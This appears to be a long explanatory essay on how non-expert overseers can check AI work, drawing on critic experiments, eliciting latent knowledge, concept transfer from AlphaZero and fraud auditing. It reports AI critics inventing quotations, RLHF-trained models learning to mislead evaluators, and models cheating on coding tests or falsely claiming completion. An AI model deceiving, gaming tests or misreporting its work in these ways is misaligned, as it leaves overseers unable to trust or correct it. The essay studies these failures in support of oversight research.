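In the other case, a critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge drew up a table of checks in which the program handled zero as a special case, although the program contained no such case, and confidently dismissed the objection. Someone reading the table would probably have thought the judge had checked carefully.

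The first judge had also done some checking before the critic intervened, but only with the inputs it had been given. The practice owner did much the same when she tried a correct password and a wrong one.

### When the judge can't check

A person who lacks the relevant concept often can't meet the second condition. If a critic tells the practice owner that her table has no row-level rule, she can't check this by looking at the table. She can only decide whether to trust the critic, as the judges in the unsuccessful pairs did.

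Oversight may still work despite this. In the successful pairs, the judge's score with a critic was within three points of the critic's own score, so a judge that copied the critic's verdict would have done about as well. The owner could also copy the verdict without understanding anything, provided she has an honest critic that is usually right.

The critics in these experiments had no reason to deceive, and most of their errors were failures to object to a wrong solution. But training can teach a critic to deceive, as in the mathematics experiments by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, where a critic facing a weakened judge learned to invent quotations. An owner who copies the critic's verdict can be misled by any such habit, so she needs an independent reason to trust the critic, such as a track record.

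The results for Gemini 3 Flash offer some hope, though. It could solve only 13% of the logic puzzles but gained as much from a critic as did a judge that could solve 65% of its problems. Apparently a judge doesn't need to be able to do the work, as long as it can check the detail the critic points out. The tree critic gave both a general reason and an input on which the program would fail, and someone who didn't follow the reason could still have run the program on that input. A good critic of the physiotherapy application would likewise tell the owner both what is missing and what to click.

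These judges were all AI models working on code and puzzles, and even the weakest had probably encountered most of the concepts it needed. Elasky and colleagues expect that critics could also expose a hidden assumption in a research proposal, but haven't tested this.

### People who researched an AI's answer

Recchia and colleagues tested people on subjects they didn't know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions.

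In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, spending about seven minutes per question. They got 55% right unaided and 71% after talking to GPT-3.5. They would have done better by copying the AI's answer every time. Before the conversation, half of them also read an AI-written argument for each of the two answers. This half scored 73% and the others 69%, but the difference was not statistically significant overall.

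The arguments did seem to help when the AI was wrong, which is when an overseer most needs help. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. They also read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the AI's answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person had got the AI to contradict itself or had pieced the answer together from several replies. An AI that lied consistently would be harder to catch this way.

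The second experiment bears more directly on where to look. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half of them also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up to check its answer. For a Lojban translation, one suggestion was to find the exact meaning of a particular verb.

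| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People with GPT-4's answer | 74% |
| People with GPT-4's answer and its suggestions | 73% |
| Ten people with web search only | 73% |

The suggestions made no significant difference to accuracy. Compared with people who didn't have them, people who did moved towards GPT-4's answer just as much when it was wrong and a little less when it was right. Opposing experts had a similar effect on jurors, making them sceptical of sound studies as well as flawed ones.

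Part of the problem was that many of the suggestions were unhelpful. For each of the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, a specialist judged which of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Every question had at least one useful suggestion, but on average only 39% were useful, or about two in six. Even among the suggestions that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, only 55% were useful. A non-expert needs some idea of what might be wrong to pick out the useful ones, so using the suggestions required some of the knowledge they were supposed to replace.

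### Finding nothing wrong

Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. One participant who was almost certain of a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

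Finding nothing wrong can justify more confidence, depending on how likely the search was to find a fault if there was one. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and a search never turns up a false objection to a right answer. After finding nothing, a specialist whose search would expose 80% of wrong answers can go from 75% to about 94% confidence, while a layperson whose search would expose 10% of them should go to about 77%.

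People who lack the concepts may not realise how weak their search was. They look up several statements from the answer, find them true, and feel they have tested the answer. This could produce the same result even if they had no preference for agreeable evidence, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

GPT-4's answer may also have held some people back. The scores of the ten people who had only web search varied far more than those of the other groups. Two of them got 88% and 90% right, better than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while another two got only 50% and 58%. The group was small and Recchia and colleagues didn't assign people to it at random, so the result may not hold up. If it does, it would be a reason to let an overseer form an opinion before she sees the AI's, at least if she is good at research.

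GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old, and a current model could probably suggest better things to look up. It would also make fewer mistakes that a person could find in 20 minutes of searching.

### What training leaves behind

The participants in these studies judged ordinary AI mistakes. As Bowkis and colleagues argue, training on people's approval could make the remaining mistakes harder to find.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a model on people's judgements. People then assessed the models' work under time limits. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks, though nobody had instructed the models to mislead anyone. People mistook wrong work for right work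 considerably more often than before the training.

A critic would help the reviewer catch more errors, but not all of them. In the earlier example of a hundred errors, the reviewer recognises fifty. Suppose a critic points out thirty of the others and the reviewer accepts twenty of those criticisms. Training now removes seventy errors instead of fifty. Of the thirty that remain, the critic reported ten but the reviewer dismissed them, and neither noticed the other twenty. The ten dismissed criticisms are worth keeping because a specialist could look at them later, but there is no record of the twenty unnoticed errors.

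That last group could be large if the critic resembles the AI it checks. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI agents with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the same training data tend to make the same mistakes. The critics in the experiments with five pairs were copies of the model that wrote the solutions. They still caught many of its errors, because checking a solution is often easier than producing one, but they would be unlikely to supply an idea that the model lacked.

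A critic may also have no particular place to point to. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each give evidence that a new AI is not scheming. Each paper is sound given its assumptions, but all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. A critic could check each paper and find no error, because the mistake is counting them as ten independent pieces of evidence.

Bowkis and colleagues don't claim that today's errors are usually this subtle. They cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished one in 29% of attempts. Reviewers can still catch many errors like these fairly easily. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about the errors that will be left once training has removed these.

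### Can an AI critic judge research?

For work such as safety research, a critic would also need to recognise which problems matter. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured whether AI models share experienced researchers' views on this. An AI wrote research proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher strongly preferred one to the other.

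Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time when it reasoned at length, but only 48% with little reasoning. Guessing would usually give a score between about 40% and 60% on a test of this size, and every other model, including several released after Fable 5, scored within that range.

The test measures agreement with experts, who also found the task difficult, so a model that disagreed with them might occasionally have been right. Before Baig and colleagues introduced the discussions and kept only confident judgements, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, about as often as they would by chance. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

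AI does much better when judged by experimental results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and had them design experiments, which a separate AI carried out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert to reach the same score, although the margin is uncertain. These results don't contradict TASTE, because designing experiments towards a known score is a different skill from choosing which questions deserve an experiment. But they suggest that AI may be able to produce research long before it can tell a non-expert whether that research addresses the right problem.

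Each proposal in TASTE answered a question. Both researchers and models were instructed not to judge a proposal mainly by how well it did so, but the models did anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. This error would matter for the practice owner too, because a critic that made it would compare the physiotherapy application with the owner's request. The owner asked for a login but didn't mention who may read which rows.

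## Can a teacher or the AI supply the missing concepts?

The practice owner would have written a different request if somebody had first taught her about row rules. Detailed cross-examination may have taught some mock jurors to care about a control group, but they only had to apply the idea to the study in front of them. An overseer needs to be able to apply a lesson months later, to faults that look different from the examples.

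### A three-minute lesson about fraud

Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, measured how long such a lesson lasts. They divided 1,976 US adults at random into three groups. One watched a three-minute video, one read the same material as text, and one had no lesson. The lesson covered five sales tactics: promising huge returns, posing as an expert, claiming that many others have already invested, hurrying the buyer, and giving gifts so that the buyer feels obliged. (The FINRA Foundation, which paid for the survey about a guaranteed 25% return, also supported this trial, and two of the researchers worked there.)

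Everyone then read two fraudulent pitches and a genuine one for a share fund, and rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to invest. One fraudulent pitch offered at least 2% a day and guaranteed that the money would be safe. Compounded over the minimum term of 180 days, that rate would turn $1,000 into about $35,000. People who had no lesson still found the fraudulent pitches slightly more attractive than the genuine one.

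| Average willingness to invest | No lesson | Text only | Video only | Lesson and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine pitch, straight after the lesson | 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.8 | – |
| Fraudulent pitches, straight after the lesson | 5.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 | – |
| Fraudulent pitches, six months later | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The lesson worked very well at first, but without a reminder its effect had disappeared after six months. Half of the people who had the lesson were assigned a reminder at three months, using the version of the lesson they had not yet seen. At six months, this group was still warier of fraud than people who had no lesson, but by only about a quarter of the original effect. Even so, they preferred the fraudulent pitches to the genuine ones, which they rated 4.6.

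The reminder mostly helped people who already knew more about finance. Burke and colleagues found no clear benefit for the least financially literate third. Among the third with the lowest scores on cognitive tests, those who had only read the text were later less worried about losing money to the fraudulent pitches than those who had no lesson. This result comes from one of many subgroup comparisons, so it may be due to chance. But a short lesson seems to help people with the largest gaps in knowledge the least.

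### New frauds with familiar signs

After six months, Burke and colleagues also showed participants two fraudulent pitches that were new to everyone. The results for these two pitches alone were much the same, so people who got the reminder weren't just remembering particular offers.

But the new frauds used tactics from the lesson. One was a precious-metals fund that supposedly could not lose value and would make high profits quickly. The other guaranteed 4 to 5% a quarter and claimed to have a million investors. The pitches for both genuine funds acknowledged that their value could go up and down. Someone who had learned only to refuse anything that promises no losses would have sorted all six pitches correctly.

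The trial therefore shows that people can recognise a new example of a concept they have learned, but not that they can recognise a fraud that depends on a different one. The lesson's warning about unusually steady returns might have helped Madoff's investors. But the lesson also recommended checking that the seller had a licence, a check that Madoff, a prominent broker, would presumably have passed, and it didn't mention asking who holds the shares.

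An earlier trial, described in *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, tested whether a warning about one type of fraud helps people resist another. Volunteers phoned 895 past fraud victims. They warned some about one type of fraud and others about a different type, and asked the rest about television. Two or four weeks later, callers tried the first type of fraud on everyone. Both warnings helped. The matching warning led to more outright refusals, but its effect seemed to fade, while the other warning's effect did not.

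This is more encouraging because people resisted a fraud nobody had described to them. But they may have just become warier of strangers on the phone, which wouldn't help them tell which offers are genuine.

### Finding new ideas in a chess program

Human teachers can pass on only concepts that some person already has. If an AI uses concepts that no person has, people would have to learn them from the AI. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

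When AlphaZero evaluates a position, its network produces long lists of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of weights, v, with one weight for each activation in a list, z. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score, v · z, for how strongly the concept is present in the position.

To find the weights, they used the search that AlphaZero carries out before it moves, in which it compares possible continuations of the game. They took the continuation it preferred and a worse one, and looked for weights that gave the preferred one a higher score at every step t:

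v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ are the activations along the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ those along the worse one. Suppose there are only three activations, and they are (4, 1, 2) for the better position and (1, 1, 5) for the worse one. The weights (1, 0, 0) give scores of 4 and 1, so they fit. Many other weights would fit too, so Schut and colleagues compared the preferred continuation with several worse ones and favoured weights that were mostly zero. (For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.)

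This produced many candidates, some of them familiar ideas and others specific to a single position. Two tests narrowed them down.

The first was whether another AI could learn the concept. Schut and colleagues collected other positions to which the same weights applied. They chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions, so that the concept would be new to it. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, mostly because of the 20% limit.

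The second test was whether the concept was new to people. Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each list of weights from patterns in the activations that grandmasters' games produce, and then from the patterns that AlphaZero's own games produce. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the more accurate reconstruction. This eliminated 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first test, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both. A concept could pass the second test even if some grandmasters knew it, as long as it had left little trace in the sample of human games.

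### Four world champions

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn these concepts. Each solved about four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
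|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 25% | 47% |

Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, which made it worthwhile for AlphaZero to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying and two of four afterwards.

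The study had no control group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions in between, so some of the gain could be due to practice or an easier second set. The grandmasters might also have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who already routinely look for unusual ideas. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

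Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, an overseer would have a harder time. The grandmasters were some of the best players in the world, and the concepts they saw had passed a test of whether a learner could pick them up. An overseer needs the concept that exposes the fault, however hard it is to teach. Even Schut and colleagues weren't sure exactly what the puzzles for one concept had in common. A grandmaster can use an idea she can't put into words, but the practice owner would need to describe the concept clearly enough to ask for it.

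Another chess study suggests that the problem may be worse in the parts of a model that contribute most to its performance. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a model that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the model's early layers, but with only 50 to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength.

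### New words for people and models

If people and AI systems have different concepts, they may need new words. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose creating words for human concepts that a model lacks and for model concepts that people lack.

A language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers. To create a new word, researchers add another list and train the model on prompts that contain the word, each paired with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training changes only the new word's numbers, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

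One new word taught Google's model Gemma to vary its answers. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma usually said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses would find a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. Its guesses became much more varied when the prompt included the new word.

An overseer would be more interested in the other direction, learning a concept from the AI. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own answers and trained a new word on the difference between its highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when they asked for one that was extremely good in this sense, but refused on safety grounds when they asked for one that was extremely *not* good. Refusals were often the answers it had scored lowest, so a person could learn something about Gemma's standards by trying out the word. The effect was small, though, with average scores of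 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

One objection is that people can describe any concept in existing words if they use enough of them. Hewitt and colleagues reply that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine with other ideas. They also acknowledge that having a word for something doesn't mean understanding it. The practice owner could learn to type "row-level rule" without knowing what it does.

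However, a model might be able to explain the word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers, and asked Gemma what they meant. They tested Gemma's explanations by using them in prompts in place of the new words. On average, the new words moved the model 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the training examples, and the explanations moved it 83%.

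But an explanation can change a model's behavior without making sense to a person. When asked for synonyms of a word that stood for single-sentence answers, Gemma suggested "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" shortened its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 on average, and also shortened answers from Gemini, another Google model. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

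Something similar happened with the word for incorrect answers. Gemini summarised Gemma's replies into an explanation that called for random characters, misspellings and incomplete sentences. This explanation produced wrong answers even more reliably than the word itself, but someone reading it would think the word meant gibberish.

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method with a different model and compared it with ordinary instructions. Instructions worked about as well as a new word for short answers (both got 95% of the way) and better for answers suited to children (86% against 69%). New words therefore seem to add little when people can already say what they want. They might be more useful for concepts that people lack, but neither follow-up tested whether anyone learned such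 a concept.

### The guarded diamond

The practice owner might not need the concept of a row rule if she could ask an AI that understood her application a plain question, such as whether strangers could read the notes, and get a truthful answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it is hard to train an AI to answer truthfully when its overseer can't check the answer.

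In their example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault full of complicated machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the AI follows a certain plan. People could choose a plan whose forecast video shows the diamond in its place. But some plans might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The forecast video would then look fine, even though the predictor may have computed that the diamond will be gone.

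The proposed solution is to train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People would train it on cases where they know the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training. A direct translator gives the answer represented in the predictor's activations. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

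| What happens | Can people check it? | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in view | yes | "safe" | "safe" |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | yes | "gone" | "gone" |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture in front of the camera | no | "safe" | "gone" |

The human simulator and the direct translator give different answers only when the picture fools a person, which is the case that matters. Adding such cases to the training could make things worse, because the person would wrongly label the diamond "safe". Training would then reward the human simulator and penalise the direct translator.

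Training might also find the human simulator more easily than the direct translator. The predictor might represent the world using a description of matter that no physicist has thought of, rather than as objects such as diamonds and thieves. A direct translator would then have to identify which patterns in that description correspond to a diamond being in a vault, while a human simulator would only have to imitate how a person interprets a video.

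The physiotherapy practice has the same problem. If developers train a reporter on the owner's judgements of which applications keep notes private, the reporter may learn to predict what she would conclude after clicking through the pages. For her application, she would conclude that the notes are private.

### A remedy and a counterexample

Christiano and colleagues considered penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. A human simulator needs only the predicted video, so it should work just as well with any other predictor that forecasts the same video. A direct translator depends on how one particular predictor works internally, so it should fail with most others.

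The Alignment Research Center, which published their report, gives a counterexample in its *ELK prize results*. A reporter could first test whether the predictor was working as expected, and simulate a human as before if it was or give useless answers if it wasn't. It would then appear to depend on its own predictor as much as a direct translator does.

Nobody has shown that training would produce such a reporter. The organisation wanted methods that would work even in the worst case, so it rejected a proposal as soon as it found a plausible way for the proposal to fail. This standard is stricter than most engineers would use, but it makes some sense for an overseer who could never find out that the method had failed.

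Other researchers have preferred experiments. Collin Burns and colleagues looked for patterns in a language model's activations that correspond to truth, without using human answers. Their method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. According to the forum post *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, Burns has argued that such methods should keep working on AI systems that surpass people. The research group EleutherAI also worked on the problem, in a project described in its *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

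But consistency alone can't distinguish the two reporters. A person fooled by the picture believes that the diamond is in the vault and doesn't believe that it is gone, so her beliefs are consistent too. A pattern that represents what people believe could pass the same test.

Even a perfect direct translator might not be enough. *Is ELK enough?* (Shimi, 2022) describes cases in which, with some reasonable predictors, the translator would answer that the diamond is in the vault regardless of where it is. A translator can report only what the predictor represents, and a predictor may be able to forecast the video without tracking the diamond.

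### What the teacher leaves out

People who learn from a teacher or an AI usually can't tell whether the lessons left out the concept they most needed. Someone who has learned five fraud tactics can score full marks on a test about them and still not know there is a sixth. The grandmasters could see that AlphaZero's solutions were good, but not which ideas the selection had removed. A reporter's answer that the diamond is safe reads the same whether the reporter is translating what the AI knows or simulating what a human would believe.

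An obvious reply is to use several independent teachers, since the practice owner needs only one of them to bring up the row rule. If each of three teachers has a 30% chance of leaving it out, and these omissions are independent, all three will leave it out only 2.7% of the time.

But suppose the material all the teachers learned from has a 20% chance of lacking the rule, and that otherwise each teacher omits it 12.5% of the time. Each teacher still has a 30% chance of omitting it, but now all three omit it about 20% of the time. Adding a hundred more teachers would hardly lower that figure.

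Shared omissions seem quite likely in all three settings. People who write lessons about fraud learn mostly from frauds already caught, and AI systems often learn from much the same data. Reporters trained on one person's answers may all become human simulators, because each learns to match the same beliefs.

One suggestion for the diamond case is to train many different reporters and investigate whenever any of them reports that the diamond is gone. This helps only if at least one is a direct translator. It also fails if training has rewarded some reporters for being alarming or just for differing from the others. Even honest reporters make mistakes, and if each of ten independently raises a false alarm on 5% of safe plans, people will have to investigate about 40% of all safe plans. The practice owner would have a similar problem if five teachers each gave her ten new things to worry about.

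The overseer can still choose teachers who are likely to have different blind spots. Someone who breaks into applications for a living and someone who builds them have probably learned different things, and she can see that without knowing what either would tell her.

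## Which checks work without the concepts?

The practice owner doesn't have to learn about row rules if she can run a test designed by someone who understands access rules, such as the one with two test patients. Anyone can run that test without knowing why it works. It is an independent check, meaning that the overseen party can't influence the result. It would stop being independent if she asked the AI that built the application to run the test and report back.

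### Wirecard's missing money

Wirecard, a German payments company, reported having €1.9 billion in escrow accounts (accounts in which a third party holds money for others) at two Asian banks. An auditor could check this by asking the banks, without understanding the payments business.

According to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*, Wirecard's auditor, EY, did not check directly with Singapore's OCBC Bank between 2016 and 2018. It relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from a trustee that supposedly looked after the money. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there, Fortune (2020) reported.

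The Irish Times (2023) reports that a Wirecard manager told judges in Munich he had produced false bank statements and balance confirmations in the trustee's name. He said they went to the trustee, which sent them on to EY. If that is right, the trustee's letters to EY contained Wirecard's own claims, although they looked like outside confirmation because the trustee was a separate firm.

In 2019 Wirecard said the money had moved to the Philippines, and EY saw statements from there too. In June 2020 the two Philippine banks told EY they couldn't match the account numbers to any account. *Crisis deepens at Wirecard as auditor says $2.1 billion missing* (2020) reports that one of them said Wirecard was not a client and that the signatures on the document showing an account were forged. Four days after Wirecard disclosed the problem, its board said the money probably did not exist. A Munich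 court later declared Wirecard's 2017 and 2018 annual accounts void because they overstated its assets, but according to BTW Media, the court did not decide whether particular confirmations were forgeries.

EY's auditors almost certainly had the concept of a bank confirmation. A senior auditor at another firm told the Financial Times that this was first-day training. The confirmations failed because of the route they took. To avoid this, an overseer has to choose whom to ask, find the address herself, and get the reply directly. The SEC made a similar mistake in 1992 when it got the Depository Trust Company's records from Madoff instead of from the company itself.

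A security report that the practice owner's AI forwards to her is like a letter from Wirecard's trustee, even if it carries a reputable testing company's name. She could order the report from the company herself, but it would still cover only what the company tested, just as a bank's confirmation of a balance doesn't show whether the customer borrowed the money the day before.

### A correct proof of which statement?

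The route is much less of a problem with a machine-checked proof, because anyone can run the checking software on their own computer. The difficulty is knowing what the software has confirmed.

Nobody needs to read the 17 million lines that prove the Riemann hypothesis, but somebody has to read the statement at the end. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains, it says that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on the line with real part 1/2. (The trivial zeros are −2, −4, −6 and so on.)

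That is one sentence, but its meaning depends on the definition of the zeta function. The best-known formula, 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, gives a finite value only when the real part of s is greater than 1, and the function has no zeros there. Suppose a careless author defined the function only in that region. Then "every zero has real part 1/2" would be true because there were no zeros. The software would accept a short proof of this, and a reader who saw only the theorem's name and that the proof had passed would think someone had solved a famous problem.

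Alpöge and Claude proved a statement taken from Mathlib, so they couldn't have made it easier to prove. But Alpöge's archive also proves a more general result about a family of related functions. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes the Lean and Mathlib organisations as endorsing the proof of the classical conjecture. Anyone who wants to use the general result also needs someone to read its statement.

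An earlier AI-made proof led to a dispute about its statement. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that fluid motion, as described by the Navier–Stokes equations, can develop a singularity, a point where it stops being smooth, in a finite time. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is correct but have found it very hard to learn anything from it. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (2026) reports that the proof seems to qualify for the million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. Checking the proof in Lean can't settle whether OpenAI solved the problem that people cared about.

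Lean also can't check whether a theorem is new. Earlier in 2026, Claude proved a lesser result about the zeros of the zeta function. Anthropic had a Lean version of that proof too, but two of its mathematicians still examined the work to understand the results and how they related to earlier research.

A concept gap can therefore reappear in the definitions. Suppose an AI proves that no patient can read another patient's rows in the physiotherapy application. If "patient" means someone who has logged in, the theorem could be true even though a stranger who never logs in can read everything, as was possible on Moltbook. The owner would understand every word of the theorem but might not notice that it doesn't cover people who haven't logged in.

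### Waiting to see what happens

An overseer needs even less knowledge to judge by results. The owner could publish the application and see whether anyone complains. This works well for faults that cause frequent, visible and tolerable harm, such as a booking page that loses appointments.

Rare harm is much harder to detect this way. If a fault causes trouble in one login out of 1,000, there is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 logins will show no trouble. That chance falls to 5% after about 3,000 logins. If the harm is serious enough, even one occurrence is unacceptable.

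When harm is delayed, a long clean record may mean very little. *Finding Bernie Madoff* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2011) found that the median fraud by US investment advisers in its data had lasted five and a half years by the time of the SEC's first legal filing. Half of the advisers the SEC caught could therefore have shown a client five and a half years without such a filing. The data leave out frauds that were never caught, so the true median is probably longer.

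Relying on a track record is harder with AI because developers often replace a model within months. A five-year record would mostly cover the model's predecessors, which may have had different faults. An overseer could give a new model old tasks whose results are already known, but she would have to be sure that the model hadn't learned the answers and that the tasks could expose the fault in question.

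### Signs of motive and opportunity

Even before any harm occurs, an overseer can ask who would gain from a fault and who is in a position to hide one. Dimmock and Gerken tested how well this works for investment fraud. (The final version of their study is *Predicting Fraud by Investment Managers* (2012).)

Investment advisers in the United States must file a public form that discloses past violations and conflicts of interest. Dimmock and Gerken analysed the filings of 13,853 firms between 2001 and 2006. They built a model that used each year's form to predict whether the firm would defraud its clients in the next twelve months, and set the threshold so that the model would wrongly flag 5% of the honest cases. In the table, each firm counts once for every year it filed, so a long fraud can appear several times.

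| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud in the following year | 150 | 367 |
| No known fraud | 2,673 | about 50,800 |

The model flagged 29% of the frauds, which accounted for 41% of clients' losses, excluding Madoff and one other enormous case. But about 95% of flags were false alarms. A flag raised the probability of fraud from roughly 1% to 5%, which is a good reason for an investor to choose another firm but far too weak to justify accusing anyone.

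Using such a score takes no knowledge of options or trading records. Firms were more likely to commit fraud if they had broken regulations before, paid others for referring clients, traded with their own clients or had brokers on their staff. Choosing the signs by intuition would be risky, though. Holding clients' assets, which worried regulators after Madoff, did not significantly predict fraud in the model, perhaps because advisers who do so have to accept at least one surprise audit a year.

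The data include only frauds that the SEC detected, so some of these signs might predict which firms get caught rather than which ones commit fraud. The model also did much worse among firms with no past violations to disclose, and a newly released AI has no past record to disclose either. Fraudsters who know the signs could avoid some of them, but Dimmock, Farizo and Gerken (2018) found that the model still had significant predictive power for frauds discovered after the 2012 article.

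The corresponding signs for an AI might be that training rewarded it for pleasing the kind of person who now reviews its work, or that it can edit the tests it has to pass. An overseer can find out whether either is true without knowing which faults to look for. But it isn't yet known how well these signs predict faults, and without figures like those in the table, she can't tell how seriously to take them.

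### Tips

Sometimes the overseer doesn't need to look for the fault because a witness reports it. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveyed its members about cases they had investigated, and its report, *Occupational Fraud 2026*, covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against their own employers. Tips uncovered 43% of them, compared with 15% for internal audits and about 2% for external audits. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%.

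These people probably weren't all better at accounting than the auditors. A warehouse worker may know nothing about accounting but can see that the goods on an invoice never arrived. Making it easy to report such things seems to help. Organisations with a hotline lost a median of $100,000 over 11 months, while those without one lost $150,000 over 17 months. Organisations with hotlines may also be better run in other ways, so the hotline may not explain the difference. And as with investment fraud, nobody knows how many cases went undetected.

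A tip is useless if the person who receives it can't judge it or doesn't act on it, as happened with the complaints the SEC received about Madoff. The practice owner could publish an address for security reports and forward them to someone who understands them. Outsiders such as the Wiz researchers might then write to her, though a small practice is less likely to attract them than Moltbook was.

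Large organisations that hand work to AI agents could lose a good source of tips, because fewer employees would be around to notice that something was wrong. Agents could report each other, but copies of one model tend to share blind spots and may have the same reason to keep quiet.

### Specialists who rule answers out

An overseer can also combine the knowledge of several people, none of whom could judge the work alone. A cardiologist may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what illness a patient has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such judgments.

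Each question has K possible answers, with one specialist for each answer. For each question, the overseer picks a specialist at random and asks her whether her answer is the right one. If she says yes, the overseer knows the right answer. If she says no, the overseer knows only that her answer is wrong, and notes whether the AI chose it.

When the AI is right, it never matches an answer that a specialist has ruled out (assuming that specialists make no mistakes). When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong answers. The specialist has ruled out one of these at random, so the two match once in K − 1 times. If h is the share of these questions on which they match, the AI's accuracy is

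A = 1 − (K − 1) × h.

Suppose each question has four possible answers and the AI chooses the ruled-out one 10% of the time. Then it is wrong about 30% of the time and right about 70%, even though nobody has told the overseer any correct answers.

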